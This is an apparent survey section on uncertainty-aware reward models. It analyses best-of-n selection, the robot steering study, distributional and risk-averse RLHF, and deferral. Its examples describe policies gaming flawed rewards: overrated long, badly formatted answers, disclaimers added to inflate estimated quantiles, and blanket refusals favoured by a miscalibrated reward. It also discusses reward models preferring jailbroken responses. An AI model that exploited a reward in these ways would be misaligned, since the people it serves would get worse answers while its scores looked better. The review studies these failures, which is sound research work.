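### Typical responses or reliable rewards?

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the uncertainty worked best when used alone to score responses. This is odd because, if it measured only how imprecise a reward is, picking the response with the most precise reward would be no better than picking at random.

On BigBench-Hard, picking the response with the lowest prediction error was better than picking at random. At n = 1 there is only one response to pick, so all three rules have the accuracy of a random response. This can't exceed the lowest of their peaks, 17.3%. Picking the lowest prediction error at n = 512 gave 22.1%, which is at least 4.8 points higher, apart from sampling error. The prediction error must therefore contain information about quality itself. The simplest explanation is that it measures how typical a response is, and that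 typical responses are more often correct.

Format probably accounts for part of this. The prompt required the policy to put its final answer after a particular marker. In one example from *From Curiosity to Caution*, the response with the highest reward out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct response in the right format rose from 976th place to first. According to the appendix, choosing by typicality at least filters out badly formatted responses on easier problems. A simple rule that discards responses without the marker can do that without a neural network, so it would have been a useful control. A length penalty would have been another, since the reward model favoured long responses.

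Majority voting is a third natural comparison. It picks the most common final answer among the n responses, so it also favours what the policy usually writes. This preference is based on the final answer rather than the whole text.

At the best weight and n = 512, the reward model's features gave 81.0% and the random features used as a control gave 74.9%, so not every measure of novelty works equally well. This doesn't show that the prediction error finds mistakes in the reward, because the researchers didn't test the features of an ordinary language model, which has never learned to score responses and might do just as well.

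On GSM8K, combining the two signals beat using the uncertainty alone by 0.8 points at n = 512. This is weak evidence that combining them helps, because what appears to be the same configuration scores anywhere from 81.0% to 82.2% in different tables of the paper.

A more direct test would use only the incorrect responses to a question. These all have the same true quality, so typicality can't help by singling out correct ones. If responses with higher prediction error also have higher rewards within this group, the signal identifies overrated responses.

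The paper's proof assumes that the reward model is wrong only on unusual responses, so it isn't evidence for that link. It divides the features of a response into directions in which typical responses vary and directions in which they don't, and allows reward errors only in the latter. Under this assumption and with the right penalty, the share of the best available quality that the cautious rule loses approaches zero as n grows, while plain selection keeps losing a fixed share. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy was 22.1% when selecting by uncertainty alone and 11.0% when the reward was added, so the reward seems to have led to poor selections even with the penalty.

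### Hedging without an uncertainty estimate

Other methods guard against overrated responses without estimating how uncertain any score is. *From Curiosity to Caution* discusses two from 2025. Huang and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the χ² divergence to limit how far the distribution of selected responses can move from the policy's distribution. Khalaf and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the KL divergence for the same purpose, along with an approximation that takes less computation and draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution.

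The choice of divergence matters a lot at large n. If scores never tie, plain best-of-n moves away from the policy by

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}.$$

Raising n from 16 to 512 increases the KL divergence from 1.8 to 5.2 and the χ² divergence from 7.3 to 255. The χ² divergence averages the ratio of the new probability to the old, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so χ² is much more sensitive to responses that selection makes hundreds of times more likely. At large n, a limit on χ² therefore restrains plain selection much more than a limit on KL, which barely restrains it.

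This fits *From Curiosity to Caution*, which finds that the KL method improves little on plain selection and suggests that plain selection already keeps KL small. It also reports that the χ² method keeps accuracy from falling as n grows but rarely beats plain selection at its best n. The two papers share an author, Adam Block, but the criticism supports a rival method, so it should be checked independently. In the GSM8K comparison in *From Curiosity to Caution*, the prediction-error penalty limited the decline in accuracy better than the χ² method, Poisson sampling and a softened version of best-of-n. The paper doesn't describe any tuning of those three methods.

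The two methods rest on different assumptions about where the reward model's errors lie. Huang and colleagues assume only that the reward is close to true quality on average over the policy's responses, and their method is optimal under that assumption. Because the errors could then be on any response, the method limits all departures from the policy equally. The prediction-error penalty allows more searching but relies on the errors being concentrated on unusual responses.

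Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested softened selection on robots in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. Their policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Every few steps, the policy proposed up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator predicted the outcome of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers added errors to this simulator, such as 10 cm of noise in the positions of objects, and kept an accurate copy to measure true quality. They ran 60 tasks ten times each.

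With the faulty simulator, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, averaged over three types of error. The share reached 49.8% with the accurate simulator. In some cases, adding candidates lowered the share. In one group of tasks near people, it fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, though the researchers picked this group because it showed the decline strongly.

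Khattar and colleagues then replaced the top pick with a random draw in which candidate $i$ has a probability proportional to

$$e^{\beta R_i/\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is its score and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of scores among candidates. A large $\beta$ gives almost the same result as plain selection, and $\beta = 0$ picks at random. If the top candidate scores one $\sigma$ above the next, it is about seven times as likely to win at $\beta = 2$ and about 3,000 times at $\beta = 8$.

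| Planted error (n = 75) | Plain selection | Softened selection, best $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% ($\beta = 16$) |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% ($\beta = 8$) |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% ($\beta = 2$) |

Each figure is the share of 600 episodes completed safely. The gains are modest and may partly reflect chance. A difference of 4.3 points would have a standard error of about 2.9 points if the episodes were independent. Each figure on the right is also the best of four settings measured on the same tasks. Violations of the safety rules also fell, for example from 7.8% to 5.2% when the arm responded too weakly.

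This study is not evidence about uncertainty-aware reward models, because none of its scores came with an uncertainty estimate, but it does show why such models might be useful. When the researchers allowed only movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. No filter on the simulator's predictions could catch these movements, because the simulator had wrongly predicted that they were safe. An uncertainty estimate would help only if it were wide for those movements.

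### Step-by-step rewards

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, applied caution to process reward models, which score partly written solutions. They split the error of the estimated chance of success, $r$, into two parts,

$$r - q_{\text{test}} = (r - q_{\text{train}}) + (q_{\text{train}} - q_{\text{test}}),$$

where $q_{\text{train}}$ is the true success rate of the policy that produced the training data and $q_{\text{test}}$ is that of the policy in use. Suppose the training policy would finish a solution correctly 80% of the time, a weaker policy would do so 50% of the time, and the reward model predicts 0.85. The total error is 0.35, of which 0.30 comes from the change of policy. Members of an ensemble trained on the same data would share that 0.30, so their disagreement wouldn't reveal it.

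Their model, BayesianPRM, attaches 20 small scoring heads to one language model. Each head includes a fixed random network that keeps its predictions different from the others. A further network, trained on held-out data, estimates how reliable each head is for the solution at hand. The heads' scores then get weights proportional to

$$\alpha_m\, e^{-r_m/0.05},$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the estimated reliability of head $m$ and $r_m$ is its score. The final score is the weighted average.

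When two equally reliable heads give scores of 0.90 and 0.85, the result is 0.86, just below their plain average of 0.875. When the scores are 0.90 and 0.60, the result is 0.60. So the rule behaves almost like an average when the scores are close and almost like the minimum when they are far apart. BayesianPRM uses the same exponential factor as the hypothetical adversary in Hahami and colleagues' work, but it doesn't add back the penalty on the adversary, so it is more cautious at the same setting.

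The policy, InternVL3-8B, generated 16 solutions to each question in four benchmarks that combine images and text. BayesianPRM picked a correct solution for 56.5% of questions on average, compared with 55.0% for a standard process reward model, 54.3% for majority voting and 51.8% for a single response. The gain over the standard model was 3.3 points on MathVision but only 0.4 on MathVista, where the gain was smaller than the variation between training runs.

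The study's controls removed each adjustment in turn. Removing the exponential factor while keeping the same heads and reliability weights lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks and reduced the average by 0.8 points. This drop is the study's best estimate of how much caution itself contributed. Removing the reliability weights while keeping the exponential factor lowered the average by 0.6 points.

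Qiao and colleagues also measured calibration, which did not reliably predict how well a model selected solutions. BayesianPRM had the lowest calibration error (an ECE of 0.19, against 0.26 for the standard model) and selected best. But two other models, BetaPRM and DreamPRM, had a higher ECE than the standard model (both 0.29) and still selected slightly better than it did, with averages of 55.7% and 55.6%. The calibration test used partial solutions to many different questions, whereas best-of-16 depends on differences between solutions to the same question.

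### Comparing the studies

The table covers the four tests since 2023 that changed the selection rule. It omits the best-of-n test by Lou and colleagues because that test used only the mean rewards.

| Study | Policy and scorer | Candidates | True quality | Effect of the cautious rule | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | 1.4-billion-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward model | Pool of 12,500 | Gold reward model | Less decline at large n | Same mean rewards without the penalty, plain ensembles |
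| *From Curiosity to Caution* | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, OASST | Up to 512 | Correct answers | +9.6 points on GSM8K, +1.6 on MATH-500 and +9.3 on BigBench-Hard at n = 512 | Same rewards without the penalty, uncertainty alone, random features |
| Khattar and colleagues | π0.5, simulator with planted errors | Up to 75 | Safe completion of tasks | +1.3 to +4.4 points at n = 75 | Accurate simulator, one candidate |
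| Qiao and colleagues | InternVL3-8B, 20 scoring heads | 16 | Correct answers | +0.8 points for the exponential factor | Each adjustment removed in turn |

A cautious rule can recover only what plain selection loses, and that loss depends on the reward model, so the second-last column does not rank the methods. OASST was so misleading on BigBench-Hard that plain selection ended at 1.7%, which left a great deal to recover. With the standard process reward model in the study by Qiao and colleagues, plain selection still beat a single response at n = 16, so caution had much less to correct.

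The choice of n changes the result too. On GSM8K, the prediction-error penalty beats plain selection by 9.6 points if both use n = 512, but by only 1.8 if plain selection may use its best n. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty is 9.3 points ahead in the first comparison and 6.3 behind in the second. Qiao and colleagues report only n = 16, where a rule designed to prevent decline at large n is unlikely to show much benefit.

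The tests also report results in different units. A point of accuracy on GSM8K, where most responses are correct, isn't equivalent to a point on MATH-500, where most are wrong, and neither can be converted into a gold model's score or a measure of whether a robot completed its task safely. A fair ranking would require testing all the rules on the same responses with the same reward model.

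## Testing risk-averse choices of responses and policies

In the best-of-n tests, caution was a way to raise average quality by avoiding overrated responses. Developers may also want caution that slightly lowers the average but leads to fewer bad outcomes. To test whether caution achieves this, an evaluator first has to know which bad outcomes the developers want to avoid. Raters may disagree about a response, so that an answer most users like upsets a few. A policy may answer well on average but badly now and then. Or the reward function used to make the choice may be wrong, which could make a policy worse on nearly every prompt.

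| Risk | What varies | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree about a response | The person judging it | Several people who did not label the training data rate each chosen response, with results for each group |
| A policy sometimes answers badly | The prompt and the response drawn | An independent measure of quality grades a large sample of responses, with results for the worst few per cent |
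| The reward function is wrong | The reward function | The evaluator compares true average quality with that of the reference policy, over many reward models |

Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others. For example, a policy that refuses every request may cause little disagreement and never produce a shocking answer, but if the reward function overrates refusals, the policy is worse than the one it replaced.

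### Disagreement between raters

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues named their mean-and-variance and categorical reward models "distributional preference learning". They wanted a distribution because an ordinary reward model combines conflicting judgements in an odd way. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on raters with different values ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

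In one example from the literature, 60% of raters value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For response B, 90% of raters give a value of 3 and the rest give 1. Everyone values response C at 2. A has the highest mean (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C) and beats each rival in 60% of comparisons. B beats A in only 40% of comparisons but beats C in 90%, so it wins 65% overall and an ordinary reward model ranks it first. Such a model is therefore not a reliable risk-neutral baseline. A fair test of caution compares the mean and the lower quantile of the same distributional model.

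Siththaranjan and colleagues made such a comparison with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Raters chose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, and the reward model isn't given the instruction they followed. At first the models could infer the instruction from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. To prevent this, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human raters 63% of the time when it used the same instruction. The disagreement in this test is therefore between two instructions, partly applied by a language model, rather than between groups of people with different values.

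Each of the 187 test pairs contained a safe response and a jailbroken one, meaning a harmful response to a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The team counted how often each reward model scored the jailbroken response higher. To check usefulness, they also measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) later added two methods to this comparison. Both produce a set of complete reward functions instead of a distribution for each response. One is Bayesian reward extrapolation, a 2020 method by Brown and colleagues that samples reward functions in proportion to how well they explain the preference comparisons. The other is the paper's own method, Pareto-optimal preference learning. It goes through the preference comparisons one by one in a random order and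 keeps only the candidate reward functions that rank each pair correctly, or all the remaining candidates if none does. When one candidate is left, it goes into the next generation. Repeating this with new random orders and small random changes to the candidates produces reward functions that satisfy different and sometimes conflicting groups of comparisons.

| Model trained on both kinds of comparison | Score used | Prefers the jailbroken response | Helpfulness accuracy |
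|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Bayesian reward extrapolation | Mean | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| Bayesian reward extrapolation | 10% quantile | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| Pareto-optimal preference learning | Mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
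| Pareto-optimal preference learning | 10% quantile | 15.0% | 65.7% |

Using the quantile instead of the mean reduces the number of jailbroken responses the categorical model prefers from 60 to 25, out of 187. Since both scores come from the same model, this is good evidence that the distribution contains useful information. A developer who already has an ordinary reward model would gain less, going from 47 to 25 and losing 2 points of helpfulness accuracy. Helpfulness accuracy matters because a low jailbreak rate is easy to get by itself. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the jailbroken response just 3.7% of the time, but its helpfulness accuracy was 49.5%, no better than guessing.

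Pareto-optimal preference learning did well even without caution. Its mean score preferred 33 jailbroken responses, and the lower quantile reduced this only to 28, so most of its advantage came from a better set of reward functions. With Bayesian reward extrapolation, the lower quantile hardly changed the jailbreak rate and reduced helpfulness accuracy to roughly chance. This may be because the sampled reward functions had different zero points, which distort a quantile taken across them just as they distort an ensemble minimum. The quantile levels also differ between methods (1% and 10%), so the cautious rows are not directly comparable.

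This evaluation only compares pairs of existing responses. It does not train a policy on these rewards or use them to choose among new responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues expect a reward model that prefers jailbroken responses to produce a chatbot that writes them. This is plausible, but a policy in training can also find responses that the test pairs do not include, such as refusals of harmless requests. A downstream test would use each score for best-of-n selection or for training, then have people grade the resulting responses for helpfulness and harm.

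Comparisons also provide very little information about how strongly people dislike a response. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, while in a second population it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half. Raters split evenly between A and B in both populations, so the comparison data are identical, but the mean value of B is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover the mean from comparisons. No method can always recover a lower quantile either, since it is −1 in the first population and −3 in the second. A low quantile learned from comparisons therefore depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and testing it requires ratings that show how strongly people object.

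The spread did at least respond to conflict in the training data. Siththaranjan and colleagues computed the share of the total variance in reward that comes from differences between responses,

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(y)]},$$

where $\mu(y)$ and $\sigma^2(y)$ are the mean and variance for response $y$. For the mean-and-variance model, it was 0.89 with helpfulness data alone, 0.77 with harmlessness data alone and 0.53 with both. This makes a cheap first check on a dataset before anyone pays for repeated ratings.

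Categorical models can produce many ties when responses are compared by a quantile. The model in this test has ten possible reward values, so an exact 1% quantile must be one of those ten. An evaluator should choose a rule for handling ties in advance, because the rule could change both the jailbreak rate and the accuracy.

### Occasional bad responses

Dorka went further in 2024 and trained policies. Dorka fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3 8B on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, then trained both by reinforcement learning with the same quantile reward model. One copy received the mean of each reward distribution as its reward, and the other received the exponential utility. Sharing the reward model is a good control because a difference between the policies can't come from better estimates of the mean reward.

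The problem is that Dorka compared the policies by the reward model's own estimates of the 5% to 25% quantiles and of the mean. The cautious policy ended with higher low quantiles and about the same mean, which Dorka takes as a sign that it writes fewer very poor responses. But the cautious policy was trained to maximize an average of the quantile estimates that gives the low ones the most weight, so those estimates should rise if training works. Suppose the reward model wrongly predicts that nobody minds a long disclaimer. The cautious policy will learn to add disclaimers, and its estimated low quantiles will rise even if users like the responses less.

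Even if the 5% quantiles are accurate, a high average across a policy's responses doesn't rule out terrible ones. The 5% quantile for a response describes how its harshest critics would judge it. If every response from one policy has a 5% quantile of 0.3, the average is 0.3. If another policy has 0.4 on nine responses out of ten and −0.5 on the tenth, its average is 0.31. The second policy scores slightly higher, although a tenth of its responses are disastrous for somebody.

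*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu et al.) comes closer to addressing this risk by applying CVaR to a policy's possible responses. But the method still relies on the reward model's scores, so testing the resulting policy requires an independent measure of quality.

Such a test needs many responses, because bad ones are rare. If 300 independent responses include no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

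$$1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%.$$

Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses without a failure. Comparing two policies takes more responses. If caution halves the failure rate from 2% to 1%, an evaluator needs about 2,300 responses from each policy for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level. A reduction from 1% to 0.5% requires about 4,700 from each.

CVaR accounts for the size of failures as well as their number, but its estimate depends on few responses. The 5% CVaR of 1,000 responses is the average of the worst 50. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of this CVaR is about 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the mean, so estimating it as precisely as the mean takes about six times as many responses. Real quality scores may well have a longer lower tail, which would make the estimate less precise. The responses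 should also come from many prompts. With ten responses to each of 100 prompts, the worst 50 could all come from five difficult prompts, and the estimate would reflect those prompts more than the policy's general behavior.

Noise in the quality measure makes the tail look worse than it is, because some responses get very low scores by bad luck. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the measure adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The true 5% CVaR is −2.06, but the measured one is −2.31. Grading the same lowest-scoring responses again gives −1.84 on average, which is too high because some of them are not among the truly worst. The evaluator can report the two estimates as a range, which contains the true value as long as the noise averages zero at every level of quality and the second grading is independent of the first.

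### A wrong reward function

A reward model can lead training astray on every prompt at once. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measure this risk as the chance that a trained policy ends up no better than the policy it started from:

$$\mathrm{Risk} = P\big(J(\pi) \le J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big),$$

where $J$ is average true quality and the probability covers the randomness in the reward model and in training.

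Their method changes the RLHF objective to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $\sigma^2$ its variance. This leaves the reward alone and makes it more expensive to raise the probability of a response whose reward is uncertain.

To estimate the risk, they trained 80 policies with this objective and 80 with ordinary PPO for each of seven pairings of a language model with a reward model.

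| Language model | Source of rewards | Risk with variance weighting | Risk with ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble of ten | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B | DeepSeek V3 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | DeepSeek V3 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

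The risk is lower with variance weighting in every row. Banerjee and colleagues report all seven differences as significant, but three are not. With 80 policies per method, 0.41 against 0.48 is about 33 policies against 38, and the one-sided test they describe gives a p-value of about 0.19 instead of the reported 0.028. In the two rows with 0.24 against 0.29, the p-value is about 0.24 instead of the reported value of roughly 0.04. The other four differences are clearly significant.

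Six of the rows also take their standard of quality from the reward model itself. Gemini or DeepSeek rated each response's aesthetic value as an interval on a scale from 1 to 100. Training used a random draw from the interval, and the evaluation used its midpoint as the true reward. These rows show that variance weighting handles noise the experimenters added, but they can't show that a wide interval marks a response the model scores inaccurately. Only the GPT-2 row uses a separate reward model as the standard.

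The gains in average reward were tiny. For Mistral with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average reward was 29.25 with variance weighting and 29.21 without. If we use the reported variances and assume a normal distribution, a risk of 0.41 or 0.48 means that the average policy finished less than 0.05 points above the reference on a 100-point scale. Both methods therefore left little improvement to protect against risk.

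The weighted penalty may also lower risk because it is larger overall. In the algorithm as written, ordinary PPO gives the KL term a weight of 1, while an interval 20 points wide gives it a weight of $20^2/12$, or about 33. A stronger penalty keeps policies near the reference and makes their results vary less, regardless of which responses are uncertain. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the ratio of the variance of results under ordinary PPO to that under their method fell from 4.5 to 1.8. They attribute this to the spreads becoming more alike, but the penalty also became weaker overall. Comparing their method with a version that gives every response the same weight, equal to the average variance, would separate the two explanations.

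*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) is another paper by the same team. It has an earlier date, but its current text cites work from 2025 and reads like a revision of the other paper. The two share their opening examples and a simulation, so they aren't independent evidence, but their methods and main experiments differ.

In this version, the reward itself changes. The new score for a response is

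$$S(x,y) = \frac{\hat r(x,y) - c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)},$$

where $c_x$ is the average reward for the prompt, with more certain rewards counting for more. Suppose three responses have rewards of 6, 4 and 1 and variances of 4, 1 and 1. Then $c_x$ is about 2.9 and the scores are 0.8, 1.1 and −1.9, so training favours the second response over the first. A lower-bound score with one standard deviation would still favour the first, by 4 to 3. The methods also differ on poor responses. If the model gives a response a low reward but is very unsure of it, the new score is close to zero and the policy mostly leaves that response alone, whereas a lower-bound score pushes it down further.

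Banerjee and colleagues prove that moving the policy in the direction of these scores gives the lowest possible risk among a broad family of small updates, if the reward estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true reward and their errors are independent between responses. The general theorem allows correlated errors, but the experiments use only a variance for each response. The centring assumption is the most important because it excludes a reward model that consistently overrates long answers.

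The training experiments used 20 reward heads on a shared 1-billion-parameter language model. On average, the heads ordered held-out pairs correctly only 58.6% of the time, which left many errors to guard against. A separate reward model from AlpacaFarm, a project that collected human preferences, provided the standard of quality. The comparison also included the usual variance penalty, with $\lambda = 0.1$. Each cell in the following table gives the chance of ending below the reference.

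| Language model | Limit on movement | Ordinary PPO | Mean minus 0.1 times the variance | Score divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.5 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8 | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

These results are stronger than those in the other paper, because the evaluation doesn't use the reward model being tested and all three methods have the same limit on how far the policy can move. The policies may still move different distances within that limit, so an evaluator should compare how far they moved and how much true quality they gained before attributing any improvement to the variances. The AlpacaFarm standard may also share some errors with the reward heads, whose training comparisons came from the same project.

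The variance penalty barely changed the risk in these experiments. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the units of the rewards, so 0.1 may have been too small. In a simulation with 50 options, however, raising $\lambda$ to 1 led to a risk of 29%, compared with 16% for no penalty. The simulation draws the variances at random, apparently without regard to true quality, so a penalty steers the policy away from options that are no worse than the others. This fits the earlier point that a penalty helps only where uncertain options tend to be overrated.

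Risk in this sense counts a policy that ends up 0.01 below the reference the same as one that ends up 5 below, so it should be reported with either average true quality or the average loss among the policies that fall short. Measuring risk also requires training many policies, since each one provides only one observation. Even with 80 policies, a measured risk of 5% has a 95% interval from about 2% to 12%.

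### Choosing between finished policies

A developer choosing among finished policies faces a simpler question, because training is over and only the reward function is in doubt. Brown and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with Bayesian reward extrapolation. According to Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, the method samples many reward functions from the posterior and uses them to set high-confidence limits on a policy's performance, which can also expose policies that exploit the reward. The developer computes each policy's average reward under every sampled reward function, then takes a low quantile of those averages, called the value at risk. Ranking policies by this value favours those that do reasonably well under nearly all plausible reward functions.

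Suppose four reward functions are equally likely, and the developer can deploy policy P, deploy policy Q or keep the reference policy.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Mean | Chance of falling below the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 10 | 9 | 8 | −5 | 5.5 | 25% |
| Policy Q | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 0% |
| Reference | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | n/a |

The mean favours P. Value at risk favours Q at the 20% level, by 4 to −5, but favours P at 30%, by 8 to 5, because the one bad case no longer counts. CVaR at 30% still favours Q, by 4.2 to −2.8. The definition of risk also matters. Banerjee and colleagues count a tie with the reference as a failure, and Q ties with it under function 4, so both policies have a risk of 25% by their measure.

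If the four probabilities are right and the developer cares only about average quality, P is the better choice. Relative to the reference, P gains 6, 5 and 4 in three cases and loses 9 in the fourth, while Q gains 1 in three cases and equals the reference in the fourth. With losses weighted by $w$, the averages are $(15 - 9w)/4$ for P and 0.75 for Q, which are equal at $w = 4/3$. Q is therefore the better choice if each point below the reference does over a third more harm than each point above it does good.

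A developer who knew which reward function was right could do better than either rule by deploying P under functions 1 to 3 and keeping the reference under function 4. The average would be 7.75, which is 2.25 more than always choosing P. Because the gaps are large, people could probably tell whether P gains at least 4 points or loses 9 by rating a modest sample of its responses against the reference's.

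Testing the decision rule is harder, because one choice between two policies is a single observation. If P turns out well, that doesn't show that the mean is the better rule. The evaluator can repeat the test by training reward models on different samples of the comparisons, using each rule to choose from a pool of policies every time, and measuring the true quality of the chosen policies. Each policy's quality needs to be measured only once. The conclusion still depends on how varied the pool is, and using thousands of prompts doesn't make up for having only five policies.

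### Why spreads for single responses are not enough

It is tempting to estimate a policy's uncertainty by averaging the spreads of its responses, but the result can be far too high or too low for the policy's average reward. What matters is whether the errors on different prompts go together. If every response has a spread of $s$ and the errors on any two prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average over $N$ prompts is

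$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\rho}.$$

For 1,000 prompts and a spread of 1:

| Correlation between errors on two prompts | Uncertainty of the policy's average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 |

Errors almost cancel out across prompts if they are independent, but not at all if they are fully shared. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice on any pair of prompts, triples the uncertainty. Correlated errors are likely when a policy has a consistent style. If P writes long answers and the reward model's estimate of how much people value length is uncertain, the same error recurs on every prompt.

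An evaluator can use an ensemble to estimate the uncertainty in a policy's average reward by averaging each member's scores over all prompts and then computing the spread of those averages. Computing the spread for each response first discards information about how the scores are correlated across responses. It also helps to subtract each member's average for the reference policy from its average for the policy being tested, which cancels any constant that the member adds to all its scores.

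Measurements by Banerjee and colleagues show how much difference such a subtraction can make. They had ten reward heads score the pairs in RewardBench and computed the variance across heads, both for the preferred response's score and for the gap between the two responses' scores.

| Type of prompt | Average variance of one score | Average variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
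| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the heads' errors on the two responses were independent and equally large, the variance of the gap between the scores would be about twice that of one score. It is much smaller in every category. On reasoning prompts it is nearly zero, although the level of the scores varied between heads. On chat and safety prompts, the gap also varied noticeably. Much of the raw variance may therefore be irrelevant to the choice between responses, which also casts some doubt on dividing by it in training. Centring each head's scores within a prompt first would remove the irrelevant part, but it would not reveal errors that all the heads share.

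Disagreement between people adds up across prompts in the same way, as Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues point out for tasks with several steps. Suppose one group of users values responses A and B at 10 and response C at 0, and an equally large group values A and B at 0 and C at 10. A distributional reward model gives all three responses the same distribution, an even split between 0 and 10. But a policy that gives A to one prompt and B to the next earns 20 from the first group and 0 from the second, while a policy that gives B and then C earns 10 from each. An evaluator needs a separate reward function for each group, or ratings labeled by rater, to tell these policies apart.

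## Testing decisions to abstain, defer or stop sampling

A system should abstain, defer a case or draw more responses only when the chance of an error is high enough to justify it, so it needs calibrated probabilities. Correctly ranking cases from most to least doubtful doesn't show at what point a check stops being worthwhile.

Suppose a wrong pick adds a loss of 1, and using a stronger judge that is right 90% of the time adds a loss of 0.1 per case. Deferring then loses 0.2 on average, with 0.1 from using the judge and 0.1 from the judge's errors. Keeping the case loses $1-p$ on average, where $p$ is the reward model's chance of being right, so deferring is better when $p$ is below 0.8. If the reward model outputs 0.85 when $p$ is 0.7, the system keeps the case and loses 0.3 on average instead of 0.2. Underconfidence also increases the loss, because if the model outputs 0.7 when $p$ is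 0.85, the system defers and loses 0.2 on average instead of 0.15.

The judge's 90% accuracy has to hold on the cases that the system would defer, which may be harder than average. If the judge is right on only 75% of them, the expected loss from deferring is 0.35, and the system should keep a case with $p = 0.7$ rather than defer it. Abstaining is simpler because no judge is involved. If the loss from giving no verdict is 0.25, the system should abstain when $p$ is below 0.75.

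### Selective accuracy and total cost

To draw a selective accuracy curve, the evaluator sorts the cases by the reward model's stated certainty, keeps the most certain share $k$, and plots the accuracy on those cases, $A(k)$, against $k$. If each deferred case costs $d$ in total (0.2 in the example), the average cost per case is

$$C(k) = k\,(1 - A(k)) + (1-k)\,d.$$

Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of 500 easy cases, 85% of 300 medium ones and 70% of 200 hard ones, and its certainty scores rank the three groups correctly.

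| Cases kept | Accuracy on kept cases | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 87% | 0.130 |
| Easy and medium (800) | 91% | 0.110 |
| Easy only (500) | 95% | 0.125 |
| None | n/a | 0.200 |

Accuracy keeps rising as the system defers more cases, but loss is lowest when it defers only the hard ones. If the model's certainties for the three groups are 0.98, 0.92 and 0.85, the accuracy curve stays the same because the groups are still ranked correctly. But a system that applies the 0.8 threshold then keeps every case, and its loss is 0.130 instead of 0.110.

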